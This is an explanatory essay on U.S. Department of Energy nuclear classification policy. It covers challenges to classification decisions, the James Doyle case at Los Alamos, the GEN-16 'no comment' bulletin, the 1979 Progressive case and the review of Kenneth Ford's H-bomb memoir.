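The U.S. Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) recommended that classification rest only on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security". Many commenters on the review wanted "high fences" around the most sensitive subjects and much of the rest released. The group also distinguished military plans, which can stay secret because nobody else can derive them, from facts of nature, which any skilled investigator can rediscover. But a fact learned from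 nuclear explosions may stay secret for a long time, because few countries can repeat the experiment. By this reasoning, the department had little hope of protecting the general physics of hohlraums once Japan had powerful lasers, but could still protect data from weapons tests.

The review led to many declassifications, and then the pace slowed. In its 2001 list of decisions, the department predicted that new ones would remain infrequent. Some slowing was natural after such a large review, but the politics had also changed. Since October 1998, under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, agencies have had to check many old records page by page for nuclear secrets before declassifying them. Allegations that China had spied on the weapons laboratories followed in 1999. These were disputed, but official reviews harshly criticized the department's security. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson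 changed the department's policies on computer security, foreign visitors and declassification, partly because Congress was proposing stricter measures, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

The U.S. Department of Energy also began to look for nuclear secrets in records that were already public. In August 2002 it reported to Congress that it had examined about 1.5 million more such pages. That year's list of declassification decisions was the last. The Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* reported that, unlike the earlier lists, it was marked "Official Use Only" and became public only after an information request. An advisory panel on openness ended in 2006 when the department abolished its parent board. In 2018 the department removed the panel from its regulation, along with a yearly report on classification decisions that only one person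 had ever requested.

The change after 1999 made documents harder to get, but laser fusion stayed public because the department had no legal way to make it Restricted Data again. Declassification of laser fusion work also continued. The determination on LASNEX released some of the computer results that the department had withheld in 1993, and it names an official whose title dates from long after 1999.

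## Appeals and classification after publication: the Doyle case

A laboratory employee who thinks a classifier has misapplied existing policy can challenge the decision, whereas someone who proposes declassifying a fact is asking the government to change its policy. Under Executive Order 13526, the government expects employees with access to classified information to challenge classifications that they believe in good faith are wrong, and agencies must protect them from retribution.

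### How to challenge a decision

At a weapons laboratory, a challenge can go through up to five stages:

1. The author talks to the derivative classifier who made the decision.
2. The author takes the question to the Classification Office, where the Classification Officer can overrule the classifier.
3. The author sends a written challenge to the Office of Classification at the Department of Energy's headquarters.
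4. The author appeals to the head of the department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security.
5. If the dispute concerns National Security Information, the author appeals to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments and several other agencies.

The first two stages are informal and optional. An employee may write directly to headquarters at any time, which is most useful when the Classification Officer made the disputed decision. The written challenge need only ask why the information is classified, or why it is classified at a particular level.

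The panel cannot hear appeals about Restricted Data, because its authority comes from the executive order, which cannot override the Atomic Energy Act. A physicist can therefore appeal outside the department against a ruling on foreign relations, but not against one on weapon design. For challenges about National Security Information, government-wide rules require an agency to answer within 60 days or give a date for its answer. An employee who has no answer after 120 days can go to the panel.

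Everyone must keep protecting the information while a challenge is pending. The executive order also excludes from the challenge process any document that an author had to submit for prepublication review under a nondisclosure agreement. It is unclear how many laboratory papers this exclusion covers.

The best-known challenge at the laboratories came from James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos. In February 2013 the laboratory ruled that one of his articles contained classified information, about a week after clearing it for publication.

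### The article and its clearance

Doyle had worked on nuclear nonproliferation at Los Alamos since 1997. He held a Q clearance, had access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes and was a derivative classifier. The fullest account of his case comes from the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organisation that interviewed him and two of his former managers.

Doyle expected the article to be controversial. In 2010 he had written a piece for *Defense News* that proposed more money for research on arms reduction. According to Doyle, his division leader then told him that the laboratory would in future review articles for "message and political content" as well as for secrets. The division leader did not respond to the Center's questions. When Doyle showed a draft of the new article to another senior manager in late 2011 or 2012, the manager told him to balance it with arguments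 in favour of nuclear weapons. Richard Wallace, Doyle's supervisor, who attended that meeting, remembered that the managers disagreed with Doyle's reasoning, but said that nobody raised classification and that they would not ask the laboratory to stop publication.

Doyle's article, "Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons?", argued that nuclear deterrence was a myth and that luck had prevented nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. He wrote it in his own time, and a printed note said that the views were his own. The laboratory's rules did not require him to submit private work of this kind, but he did. On 29 January 2013 Diana Hollis, the analyst who later took charge of the Classification Office, authorised it for unlimited public release, according to *In the matter of James E. Doyle* (2014), a decision by the Department of Energy's Office of Hearings and Appeals. *Survival*, the journal of a London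 research institute, put it online on 1 February.

### The reversal

On 6 February, senior managers asked for copies of everything Doyle had published. Scott Gibbs, an associate director, told the Center for Public Integrity that a scientist in the weapons directorate had complained that the article might contain classified information. Gibbs alerted the laboratory's security investigators and called the Classification Office, which told him it had cleared the article. Within hours, the laboratory's representative in Washington called Gibbs to say that someone on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee had raised the same concern.

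The query came when Los Alamos wanted a $6.5 billion factory for plutonium weapon cores and Republicans on that committee were trying to find the money. A congressional source told the Center that the complaint had not come from the Democratic staff. A spokesman for the Republican staff would neither confirm nor deny that anyone had complained. Gibbs said that, as far as he knew, the caller had objected only to possible secrets, not to Doyle's opinions. The laboratory refused to tell Doyle who the caller was.

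Daniel Gerth, the Classification Officer, called Doyle to a meeting on 7 February. Three derivative classifiers told Gerth that they had found nothing secret in the article, and Doyle agreed with them. Gerth, who did not need a majority, ruled that part of it was classified. The Center says he overruled the others at the meeting, but the hearings office dates his ruling to 6 February, which would mean he had already decided before they made their case.

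The government has never publicly identified the classified words. The best clue is Doyle's complaint that Gerth had relied on the wrong guidance, Department of Energy bulletin WNP-136. The department issued the bulletin in September 2012, about five months before the article appeared. The redacted copy it released in 2015 is titled "Guidance on Release of Information Relating to the Potential for an Israeli Nuclear Capability". In a later lawsuit over the redactions, Chalk (2018), the head of the department's guidance office, testified in *Declaration of Edith A. Chalk* that the State Department had determined that some of the information was National Security Information.

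Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and American officials follow the same policy. Doyle's article contained the sentence "Nuclear weapons did not deter Egypt and Syria from attacking Israel in 1973". *Challenging the secret "Israel Nuclear Weapons Gag Order" WNP-136*, a campaign page by IRmep, a research group that wants the bulletin released, identifies this as the sentence that got the article classified. It implies that Israel had nuclear weapons in 1973, and an implication can be enough to make a text classified. The identification is still a guess, though the bulletin's title supports it and outside experts who read the article found no other plausible secret.

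Doyle wanted the laboratory to apply a different bulletin, GEN-16, which tells cleared employees not to comment on classified information that has become public. Gibbs told the Center that people inside the government had a "long-standing disagreement" over whether the material should be classified.

Doyle challenged the ruling and lost. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, director of the department's Office of Classification, concluded that Gerth had reasonably judged the article to be classified. The State Department's classification officials agreed that it contained classified information. These rulings are good evidence that the text fell under WNP-136, because both offices had helped make the rule. The State Department had decided that the information was secret, and Weston-Dawkes's name is at the foot of the bulletin. But for the same reason, neither office could judge independently whether the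 rule was sensible.

Because the dispute seems to have concerned only National Security Information, Doyle could probably have appealed to the interagency panel. The State Department has a seat on the panel, but officials from other agencies would also have heard the case. No public account mentions such an appeal.

### Penalties and an internal investigation

The laboratory did not ask *Survival* to withdraw the article, according to the journal's editor, and the article stayed online. The ruling mainly affected Doyle, who could no longer name the article in public or discuss it with his lawyer. The hearings office referred to it only as an article in "an international journal".

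Doyle's drafts had become classified too, and some were on his home computer. When the laboratory ordered him to bring the computer in, he refused. He told the Center for Public Integrity that he gave in because officials said he would lose a day's pay for each day he held out. A security specialist spent 20 minutes deleting drafts from the computer, which also held Doyle's bank records and one of his children's college applications. Doyle later found a copy that the specialist had missed.

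The laboratory suspended Doyle's Q clearance for a month and cancelled his work travel. The Center links both penalties to his refusal over the computer, so they were not simply a punishment for publishing. He also spent a day on leave without pay, which he said followed his complaint to the laboratory's employee concerns programme.

Later in February Doyle lost his access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes. Gibbs called this a routine step for someone whose current project did not require the access. Mark Zaid, Doyle's lawyer, pointed out that an employee can appeal when an agency revokes a clearance but not when an employer stops sponsoring it. Both men could be right, because an employer can use a routine step to punish someone, and without an appeal it is hard to tell whether this happened.

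In September 2013 David Clark, who ran the laboratory's National Security Education Center, finished a five-page report on the case for its research integrity office. He concluded that the employee, whom he did not name, had followed the rules and acted in good faith. He also found that the people who considered the article classified "were all acting in good faith", and saw no evidence that anyone had infringed Doyle's intellectual freedom. Clark was investigating his own employer, and he did not explain how he had reached the second conclusion.

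Clark was more critical of the review system. He called the guidance vague and confusing and asked how many opinions an employee had to collect before believing the result. He also mentioned another article that the laboratory had declared unclassified but the Department of Energy found to be classified after publication. He recommended telling employees clearly that they must submit private writing related to their work, though this would have made no difference in Doyle's case because he had submitted his article.

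In his ruling on the appeal, Weston-Dawkes went further and wrote that when a publication identifies its author as a laboratory employee, readers will infer that it expresses what the author learned through a clearance. On this view, a sentence that would be harmless from a university professor can be a problem when a Los Alamos analyst writes it. This is the best argument for the ruling, since Israel's arsenal was common knowledge but had not been officially confirmed. The argument is weaker for Doyle's article, which included a printed note separating his views from the laboratory's.

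### The failed whistleblower complaint

On 6 November 2013 Doyle filed a complaint under the department's programme to protect contractor employees who report wrongdoing. He asked for a finding that the article was classified in error, the return of his intelligence access, repayment of his legal fees and one day's pay, and an assurance that the retaliation would stop.

An NNSA manager dismissed the complaint in January 2014 without an investigation. Her reasons were that the programme does not cover employees who improperly disclose classified information while reporting wrongdoing, and that Doyle had alleged only a "possible" violation of security rules.

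Doyle appealed to the Department of Energy Office of Hearings and Appeals, which rejected the first of these reasons on 24 June 2014. He had disclosed the information in a journal article, not in a report of wrongdoing to an official. The ruling helped other authors, because the manager's reading could have excluded almost anyone who protested after a laboratory classified a published paper.

The office nevertheless upheld the dismissal. The programme protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a "substantial violation" of a law, rule or regulation. The office decided that Doyle had reported only his disagreement with a classification ruling, and that such a "debatable assertion" did not qualify. It also rejected the suggestion that Gerth had abused his authority, because making such rulings was part of his job.

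In a petition to the energy secretary, Zaid (2014) argued that the office had assumed an honest disagreement without letting Doyle gather evidence of anything worse. This objection was reasonable, because only an investigation could show whether Gerth had classified the article to punish its author or had merely read the guidance in a debatable way. The office could reply that Doyle's own papers were mostly about which bulletin applied. The department denied the petition in mid-September, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Letter to the Department of Energy Regarding Termination of Dr. James Doyle* (2014).

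### The dismissal

Los Alamos laid Doyle off on 8 July 2014, two weeks after the hearings office ruled against him. The laboratory attributed the layoff to a "lack of available or anticipated funding in his area of expertise", according to a *Los Angeles Times* column that Zaid attached to the petition. A spokesman added that the layoff was unrelated to Doyle's publications.

Some evidence supports the laboratory. Wallace, who had retired and spoke respectfully of Doyle's work, told the Center for Public Integrity that it had been hard in recent years to find money for Doyle's kind of expertise. Los Alamos pays most of its scientists from funding for particular projects, and few sponsors there wanted political analysis of disarmament.

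Doyle believed that the laboratory had retaliated against him. He had spent 17 months contesting Gerth's ruling, and the laboratory dismissed him while he could still ask the energy secretary to review his complaint. The dismissal also came a day after the Center asked NNSA about the article, though a laboratory would probably need more than a day to arrange a layoff. Zaid noted that Doyle was the only person in his group of 50 to lose his job, and put the odds of this at 2%. Any member of the group would have had the same odds in a random draw, so the figure does not help to distinguish retaliation from a shortage of money. The total number of layoffs is more informative, since only 14 people out of more than 10,000 lost their jobs this way in 2014, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Files Motion to Dismiss James Doyle Whistleblower Case* (2015). This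 suggests that the laboratory usually found other work for people whose funding ran out. It never explained publicly why it could not do so for Doyle.

Former White House officials and advocacy groups supported Doyle. Charles Ferguson, president of the Federation of American Scientists, wrote to the energy secretary, "It should not be possible for two reviewers to reach opposing conclusions". Frank Klotz, the head of the NNSA, replied in September 2014 that the department would review its guidance for clarity and would not tolerate retaliation for scholarly opinions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept to Review Classification Standards for Clarity* reported that Klotz had also asked the department's inspector general to find out whether the article had contributed to the dismissal.

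### The inspector general's report of February 2015

Five months later, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General published *Allegations Concerning Information Protection at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2015, DOE/IG-0935), which dealt instead with complaints about how the Classification Officer ran his office. Inspectors found six cases of misclassification and traced four of them to his failure to distribute a single bulletin in time or explain how to apply it.

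One of the four closely matches Doyle's case, although the inspectors named nobody. An analyst without the necessary guidance cleared an employee's article. After publication another employee said it was classified, and a second analyst, also without the guidance, found it unclassified. The Classification Officer then ruled that it was classified. The Center for Public Integrity confirmed through its sources that the inspectors had looked into Doyle's article.

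In another of the four cases, a manager who had not received the bulletin approved an employee's presentation, and the employee unknowingly revealed classified information at a large public event. An analyst found the mistake about two months later.

The officer told the inspectors that he had put the bulletin on a shared drive, notified his staff the next day and asked an analyst to send it to the laboratory's derivative classifiers. The analysts said he had neither notified the staff nor asked an analyst to send it. The inspectors could not reconcile these accounts, but the department's rules required him to delegate such a task in writing, and he could not show that he had. One analyst also thought the bulletin contradicted existing guidance. The officer issued an explanation only after the inspection had begun, almost two years after the bulletin, and did not distribute it properly.

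The other two cases involved the officer's own judgement. In one, he wrote a paper on a classified subject on an unclassified computer system and emailed it, encrypted, to someone at Sandia. When an official noticed that the contents were classified, the officer said he had written it on a classified system. Investigators found that he had tried to delete it from the unclassified one. In the other, he declared a research proposal unclassified when it contained secrets. After he corrected this, a copy of the original stayed in the laboratory's unclassified library for another six months.

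Staff had complained about him. Senior managers at Los Alamos National Security, the company that then ran the laboratory, told the inspectors they had total confidence in him and attributed the complaints to disgruntled employees. The federal manager responsible for overseeing the programme said nobody had told him, although he had already been sent evidence of similar problems from a headquarters evaluation. NNSA accepted the inspectors' recommendations for closer oversight and prompt distribution of guidance. Gerth, who had retired in May 2014, told the Center that the report was "technically inaccurate" and declined to elaborate.

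These findings make Hollis's January 2013 decision look reasonable. They also show a weakness in having two readers check each paper. The second reader catches a mistake only if they have guidance or knowledge the first lacked, and here the whole office lacked the same document.

Doyle had told the inspectors that the laboratory had overclassified his work, meaning that it had classified information that did not deserve it. The inspectors instead described underclassification, in which someone treats classified information as unclassified. On their account, the laboratory made a mistake when it cleared the article, and Gerth's later ruling corrected it. However, a spokeswoman for the inspector general told the Center that the inspectors had looked only at the management of the office and "did not seek to determine whether over-classification, in general, was an issue". The inspectors used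 the final ruling as their standard for what was classified, so their report is strong evidence of bad management but almost no evidence on whether the ruling was right.

The inspectors' report left the conflicting accounts unresolved, although Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a disarmament group, claimed it had found that the officer misrepresented himself to the inspectors. Doyle (2015), a letter to the energy secretary, cited an analyst's remark that the officer had not explained why he classified one article but not others on the same subject. Doyle added that in April 2013, two months after the ruling on his own article, the same officer cleared a Los Alamos publication by a member of the company's board that contained the same information. If this is accurate, it is the best evidence that the officer treated Doyle unfairly, but it also fits the inspectors' description of an officer who was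 careless with everyone's documents, including his own.

### How the case ended

When he filed the petition, Doyle also brought a second complaint, about the layoff. In it, he could argue that the laboratory had dismissed him for pursuing the first complaint, without having to prove that anyone had misclassified the article. NNSA accepted the second complaint on 5 November 2014, and mediation began on 14 January 2015.

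Jacobson (2015), in *NNSA Accepts Second Whistleblower Claim From Laid-Off Los Alamos Analyst*, reported that Doyle wanted 18 to 24 months' severance pay, along with health insurance and other benefits. The laboratory had offered him three and a half months' pay. He did not want his old job back because several of the managers involved were still there.

The two sides did not settle at the first session. Senator Edward Markey (2014) had pressed the department to finish investigating the dismissal, and in February 2015 Klotz told him again that the inspector general would look into it. On 25 August the company asked the hearings office to dismiss the second complaint. Six days later Doyle wrote to the energy secretary that the promised investigation had never happened and that the office should not rule without it.

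Since then, no settlement, decision on the second complaint or report on the dismissal appears to have become public. The Department of Energy Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Whistleblower Cases*, which lists decisions from 31 December 2015 to December 2020, does not mention Doyle. The office could have ruled in the last four months of 2015, before the list begins. A confidential settlement or a withdrawal seems more likely, since the parties had already tried mediation and a ruling in such a well-known case would probably have made news. The claim that the laboratory dismissed Doyle because of the article therefore remains unproven.

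### The ban on classifying to avoid embarrassment

Zaid's petition relied mainly on section 1.7 of Executive Order 13526. Like the department's rules for nuclear secrets, it forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes, restrain competition or "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". It also forbids them to use classification to conceal violations of law or withhold information that does not need protection. Zaid argued that Doyle had embarrassed Los Alamos and some of its officials by attacking the case for its main product, and that Gerth had classified the article in response.

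The order applied to Doyle's article because the information was National Security Information. But its ban concerns an official's purpose in classifying information. Highly embarrassing information can still be properly classified if its release would damage national security, so Doyle would have had to show that Gerth's real reason was improper.

Doyle had some evidence of the laboratory's attitude. Managers had objected to his message before publication, and the first complaint afterwards came from the directorate whose work he had criticized. But neither fact shows what Gerth was thinking. The bulletin was older than the article, and two government departments agreed that it covered the text. Gerth's ruling was also a poor way to hide an embarrassing argument, since it applied to only part of the article, probably a reference to Israel, and Doyle's case against deterrence remained publicly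 available on the journal's website.

The ruling punished Doyle far more than it concealed his views. Section 1.7 does not list punishment among the forbidden purposes of classification, although Zaid could have argued that a classification meant as punishment withholds information that needs no protection, which the section does forbid. Doyle's complaint about his dismissal was closer to the order's separate promise that people who challenge a classification will not suffer retribution.

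A bolder argument would have been that the State Department's underlying decision was unlawful. Grant Smith, the director of IRmep, made that argument when he asked for the full bulletin. American law restricts aid to countries that trade in certain nuclear technology outside international safeguards, and Smith claimed that the government kept quiet about Israel's weapons to avoid applying those restrictions. The government can answer that the executive order allows secrecy to protect foreign relations, and that an official acknowledgement might harm relations with Israel and its neighbours, though protecting those relations can be hard to distinguish from sparing an ally embarrassment.

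The Department of Energy rejected Smith's appeal in 2016, deferring to the State Department's view that the information was still classified. He sued in 2018. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year, partly because Smith had not first appealed to the State Department, according to the Department of Justice's *Smith v. U.S.* (2019). Doyle would have faced the same deference, and he also could not discuss his article openly.

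Doyle also had trouble finding anyone to decide the question. The hearings office did not mention section 1.7 in its June 2014 ruling. Doyle was representing himself at the time, and Zaid had not yet written the petition. The inspector general did not look for overclassification. The interagency panel could have reconsidered whether the information deserved protection but could not have given Doyle his job back.

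Zaid also relied on another rule in the same section. An agency that has declassified information and properly released it can make it secret again only if the agency's head approves in writing, the information is reasonably recoverable and the agency promptly reports the decision. Los Alamos could hardly have recovered an article that thousands of people could read online. But the rule covers only information that the government has declassified, and Hollis had no power to declassify anything when she approved the article. In the department's view, the reference had always been secret and she had failed to recognise it. An author who publishes with the laboratory's written approval may therefore have no protection under this rule if the Classification Officer later decides that the approval was a mistake.

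## Information that is already public

Doyle's article stayed online after Los Alamos classified part of it, so anyone could read a passage that Doyle was not free to discuss. The same can happen with any leaked or accidentally published secret, because publication does not declassify it. The Department of Energy's *Introduction to DOE Classification* (2017), a training course, teaches employees that a classified fact can stay classified after it appears on the internet, in a book or on television. Executive Order 13526 has the same rule for National Security Information, so no one can declassify a secret by leaking it.

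A leak can still lead to declassification. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, the official who declassifies nuclear secrets must consider doing so when a disclosure is "sufficiently authoritative or credible". The regulation sets no deadline and requires no particular result. It is also little help when a fact has spread through hundreds of books and websites, none of them authoritative. Wide publication matters more when the department wants to classify something new. In a subject area that the department has declassified, the director of the Office of Classification cannot classify new information that is already widespread in the open literature.

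### The "no comment" policy

People with clearances sometimes recognise classified information in books or the news. The current version of classification bulletin GEN-16, the Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014), forbids employees with access to classified information from commenting on such material to anyone without access. A comment is any activity that would let that person find the classified information, or that would confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. The department's *Statutes, Regulations, and Directives for Classification Program* still listed this version of the bulletin in August 2026.

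Sinkula explains that the policy at Los Alamos rules out denials as well as confirmations. If scientists denied the false stories, listeners could infer that the others were true. Saying "no comment" only when a question touches a secret has the same effect, so GEN-16 suggests a reply that covers a whole subject: "We do not comment on this type of information." *DOE Gen-16 Rev 2 "No Comment" Policy* (Chavez, 2020), a course for Sandia staff, describes a speaker at a public event who is asked roughly how much uranium a nuclear weapon contains and replies that he or she is unsure what is allowed and so will not comment. The reply in GEN-16 is safer because it does not hint that this particular number is sensitive.

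How employees may use a source depends partly on whether it carries classification markings. A marked document on the internet might be a leak, or it might be an old report that the government declassified without crossing out the stamps. Only the agency that produced the document can say which, and employees must treat it as classified until the agency does.

| Activity | Unmarked source | Marked source of unknown status |
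|---|---|---|
| Reading it online | Allowed* | Allowed if accidental* |
| Saving it on an unclassified computer | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Emailing it or a link to it | Allowed, without comment | Forbidden |
| Printing it | Allowed | Only on a printer whose memory clears when the power goes off |

*Unless the government has issued other instructions about a particular leak.

An employee who has only read a marked document does not need to have the computer cleaned. The department says cleaning it might draw attention to the document.

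Employees may collect articles on a subject such as uranium centrifuges, but they may not collect only those that contain classified information, because the selection would show which articles contain it. They may lend a colleague a published book on nuclear weapons. But if they have written in the margin that a technical detail is correct, the note counts as a comment, and a derivative classifier must review the annotated copy.

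A paper may cite a well-known, unmarked book that contains some classified information if nearly all of the book is unclassified and the citation does not point to the classified part. So a footnote to the whole book might be acceptable when a footnote to one page is not. The bulletin tells authors to consult their Classification Officer about such citations.

Laboratory scientists can cite a public source more easily than they can repeat what it says. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a document that takes potentially secret nuclear information from the open literature needs the same review as any other. The reviewer can treat the information as unclassified because it was officially released, but not just because someone has published it. A reviewer could therefore find that a sentence a Los Alamos physicist copied from an encyclopedia is classified in her paper, even though the encyclopedia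 remains publicly available.

Under the policy, scientists may still discuss facts they know to be unclassified, even in a subject that also has secrets. The department can make an exception and officially discuss a leaked secret, for example to protect public health.

### What an insider's words add

The argument for the policy is that readers learn something from who is speaking. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, the director of the Office of Classification, used the same argument against Doyle. A country trying to build a weapon can find many published accounts of how one works, some of them wrong. If a weapons scientist repeats one of these accounts, the country's engineers have a better idea of which to trust.

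*H-bomb headaches*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), gives an example from 1950, when *Scientific American* ran a series on the hydrogen bomb. Louis Ridenour, a physicist with no connection to nuclear weapons work, wrote the first article, and Hans Bethe, who was deeply involved in that work, wrote the second. The Atomic Energy Commission had several passages removed from Bethe's article, including a basic point about the bomb's fuel that Ridenour had made in the magazine a month earlier. Ridenour was giving an outsider's opinion, but the same point from Bethe could have told Soviet scientists that Los Alamos had looked for an easier method and not found one.

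According to Wellerstein, however, the commission generally did not try to stop people without access to secrets from speculating about them, though officials sometimes appealed privately to an editor's patriotism. Telling a writer that a paragraph was secret would have confirmed that it was correct. Officials occasionally gave such confirmation by mistake when they said "no comment" about one paragraph of a manuscript but not about the next.

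One objection to the policy is that it silences the people who know most about a subject while everyone else can discuss it freely. If a newspaper prints a false claim about a weapon, the scientists who could correct it may have to keep quiet. The department can answer that an adversary would also benefit from the correction. That answer is convincing when the claim is a rumour, but less so when other insiders have already confirmed it in print, because one more confirmation adds little. GEN-16 makes no general exception for such facts. Officials are supposed to reconsider whether they should stay classified, and if officials do not, scientists must keep treating them as secret.

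### The *Progressive* case

The government is usually reluctant to comment on outsiders' work, but in 1979 it asked a federal court to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The magazine was *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, and the article was by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had worked from public sources and interviews. The editors had sent the final version to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the department had replied that it contained secrets. The court issued a temporary order on 9 March and an injunction on 26 March. The government relied on the "born secret" reading of the Atomic Energy Act, under which even a private citizen's deductions could be Restricted Data.

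Scientists from the weapons laboratories gave evidence on both sides. Robert Thorn, the acting director of Los Alamos, supported the government in an affidavit that appears in *The United States vs. The Progressive*. Ray Kidder and Hugh DeWitt, two Livermore physicists, supported the magazine in theirs. Kidder had once had major responsibility for designing thermonuclear weapons, so even people who knew the secrets disagreed. The judge declined to appoint an independent panel of experts, reasoning that it would only produce more opinions.

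To justify the injunction, the government had to explain why the article was dangerous, which meant saying that it was accurate. DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981), in *Born Secret*, object that public government affidavits confirmed Morland's description as essentially correct, if incomplete. The four scientists worked at Argonne, a laboratory that does not design weapons, and had helped the magazine's defence. They argue that nobody could have learned from public sources that Morland was right. When they complained about the affidavits in a letter to a senator, the department classified the letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it anyway. By confirming that the article was accurate, the government had made the kind of comment that its own employees may not make.

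Two secret weapons reports at Los Alamos also supported the defence. In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), a later ruling in the case, the government acknowledged that both had been on the public shelves of the laboratory's library. Officials had declassified them by mistake, and the library removed them as soon as the error was discovered. GAO's *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979) traced the errors at the library to the mass declassification of the 1970s, which covered nearly 1.5 million documents and relied on many shortcuts.

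The magazine argued that its article revealed only information that was already available. The government replied that the two reports were the only public documents with authoritative information on building a hydrogen bomb. It did not count newspaper and encyclopedia articles, even if they contained the same ideas. This was consistent with the reasoning behind "no comment", since readers learn more from an official report than from a journalist's guess. But the position was awkward because the government's own laboratory had made the reports available to any visitor.

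On 16 September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out his own account of the bomb, partly from designs that other people had sent him. The government then dropped its suit, saying that the letter had made the information public. Publication had removed the grounds for an injunction, but under the department's rules it could not declassify anything by itself. Wellerstein thinks the government wanted to avoid losing on appeal. DeVolpi and colleagues similarly describe the letter as a way for the government to end the case without damaging the "born secret" reading. No appeals court ruled on that reading in this case.

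The Justice Department then investigated whether government scientists had leaked secrets to the people who wrote the published accounts. According to newspaper reports, the suspects included people at Livermore and Argonne. In September 1980 the department announced that it would not prosecute anyone. The Department of Energy had meanwhile given two of the Argonne scientists the clearances they needed to assist the defence, and they later wrote that neither that department nor their laboratory had pressed them to stop.

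### Kenneth Ford's memoir

Kenneth Ford, unlike Morland, had known the secrets. As a graduate student he worked on the first hydrogen bomb from 1950 to 1952, at Los Alamos and then at Princeton, where he helped calculate how the fuel would burn and how large the explosion would be. He spent the rest of his career in universities and scientific organisations. In 2013 he began writing *Building the H Bomb*, which combines memoir, history and introductory physics.

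A historian at the Department of Energy suggested that Ford submit the manuscript for review, and he did so in July 2014. William Broad's New York Times report, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hydrogen bomb physicist's book runs afoul of energy department*, describes the review. In August an official replied that the reviewers were "quite taken" with the manuscript but had some concerns. Ford met officials in late September. On 3 November Weston-Dawkes wrote that the review had found passages that "must be removed prior to publication". The 60 passages ranged from a few words to several paragraphs, included endnotes and illustrations, and totaled about 5,000 words, a tenth of the book.

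Another official told Ford that the book's discussion of design could encourage countries starting weapons programmes. Broad had the impression that the department worried most about one piece of physics, which Ford explained clearly and returned to often. The physicist Freeman Dyson had already described it in a memoir of Edward Teller that the National Academy of Sciences published in 2009.

In December Ford answered all 60 demands. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Kenneth Ford* (2015), he described several kinds of reply:

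- The passage dealt with events before or after he held a clearance, such as a Soviet test in 1953.
- Someone else who had held a clearance, such as Teller, had already published the material.
- Many published sources discussed the idea.
- In one case, the department wanted him to remove the size of the first test device. Los Alamos had given him an unclassified photograph of it with a person and a Jeep alongside, from which any reader could estimate the size.

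The photograph is the most persuasive of these replies, because the laboratory itself had released it. The first reply also fits the department's own reasoning, since Ford could not confirm from his own work a secret he had never had access to, although readers might assume he had heard it from former colleagues. The second and third show that cutting the passages would have protected little, but they do not show that the passages were unclassified, because earlier publication does not declassify anything. Ford argues in the National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015) that much of his public material came from people who had held Q clearances. If so, insiders had confirmed it long before he did. The department could still have argued that a gifted teacher adds something to scattered facts by gathering them into one clear explanation.

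Ford offered a few small changes. In two places he would say that a bomb test had "reportedly" produced a certain explosive yield, instead of stating it as fact. This would have left the numbers in the book but removed his confirmation of them, which was said to be the danger. The two sides still could not agree, and discussions ended in January 2015. World Scientific, a publisher in Singapore, was nervous but went ahead after a minor change to the contract. The book came out in March without the cuts.

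The department declined to comment. Secrecy News (2015) observed that the department had not tried to force Ford to change the text, or to block publication as the government had done with *The Progressive*. Steven Aftergood, who wrote the newsletter, saw no sign of bad faith. He pointed out that the law lets the department decide what is Restricted Data, so Ford's scientific judgement could not settle the matter. The department kept the power to act later, but no prosecution, lawsuit or claim on Ford's royalties appears to have followed. The dispute helped to sell the book, which soon led Amazon's lists in physics and military technology.

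Wellerstein thought the reviewers objected less to the book's content than to who was writing it. Nothing in the book looked secret to him, and he noted that independent historians had published the same kind of technical information. He was not a neutral judge, since he disclosed that he had helped Ford find unclassified sources and had worked for an institute that Ford once directed. He also had not yet read the whole book closely.

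He also defends the reviewers up to a point. They had to compare the manuscript with the classification guide, in which, by his account, only a few short statements about how hydrogen bombs work are approved. One of these comes with a note that any elaboration is classified. Any book that explains the subject will quickly go beyond such statements, and a reviewer can't approve it just because the same material is in the public library. Wellerstein concludes that the guide may need to change. This seems right, since the reviewers probably applied their rules correctly and still demanded the removal of a tenth of the book for little apparent benefit to security.

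### What binds former employees

Scientists who leave a laboratory lose their clearance but must still keep classified information secret. Before seeing any such information, each employee signs Standard Form 312, which the Department of Energy's *Comprehensive Security Briefing* describes as a contract never to disclose it to an unauthorised person. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the nondisclosure agreement includes a warning of criminal penalties and gives the government a right to any royalties from disclosing secrets. Employees also sign a security form when they leave and their access ends.

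It is less clear when a former employee must submit a manuscript. News reports described Ford's submission as voluntary, while Wellerstein writes that Ford had agreed to let the government check his work. Until the department revised its regulation in 2018, it required people with authorised access to nuclear secrets to have a text reviewed before public release, and Ford had given up secret work decades earlier. The Code of Federal Regulations now requires anyone who writes or possesses material that potentially contains Restricted Data, with or without such access, to have it reviewed before releasing it. A retired weapons physicist who wrote the same book today would therefore find it much harder to call the review optional.

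GEN-16 is narrower because it covers employees who currently have access to classified information. Its detailed rules on footnotes and emails do not directly apply to someone who has retired and given up a clearance, though that person still may not reveal or confirm a secret.

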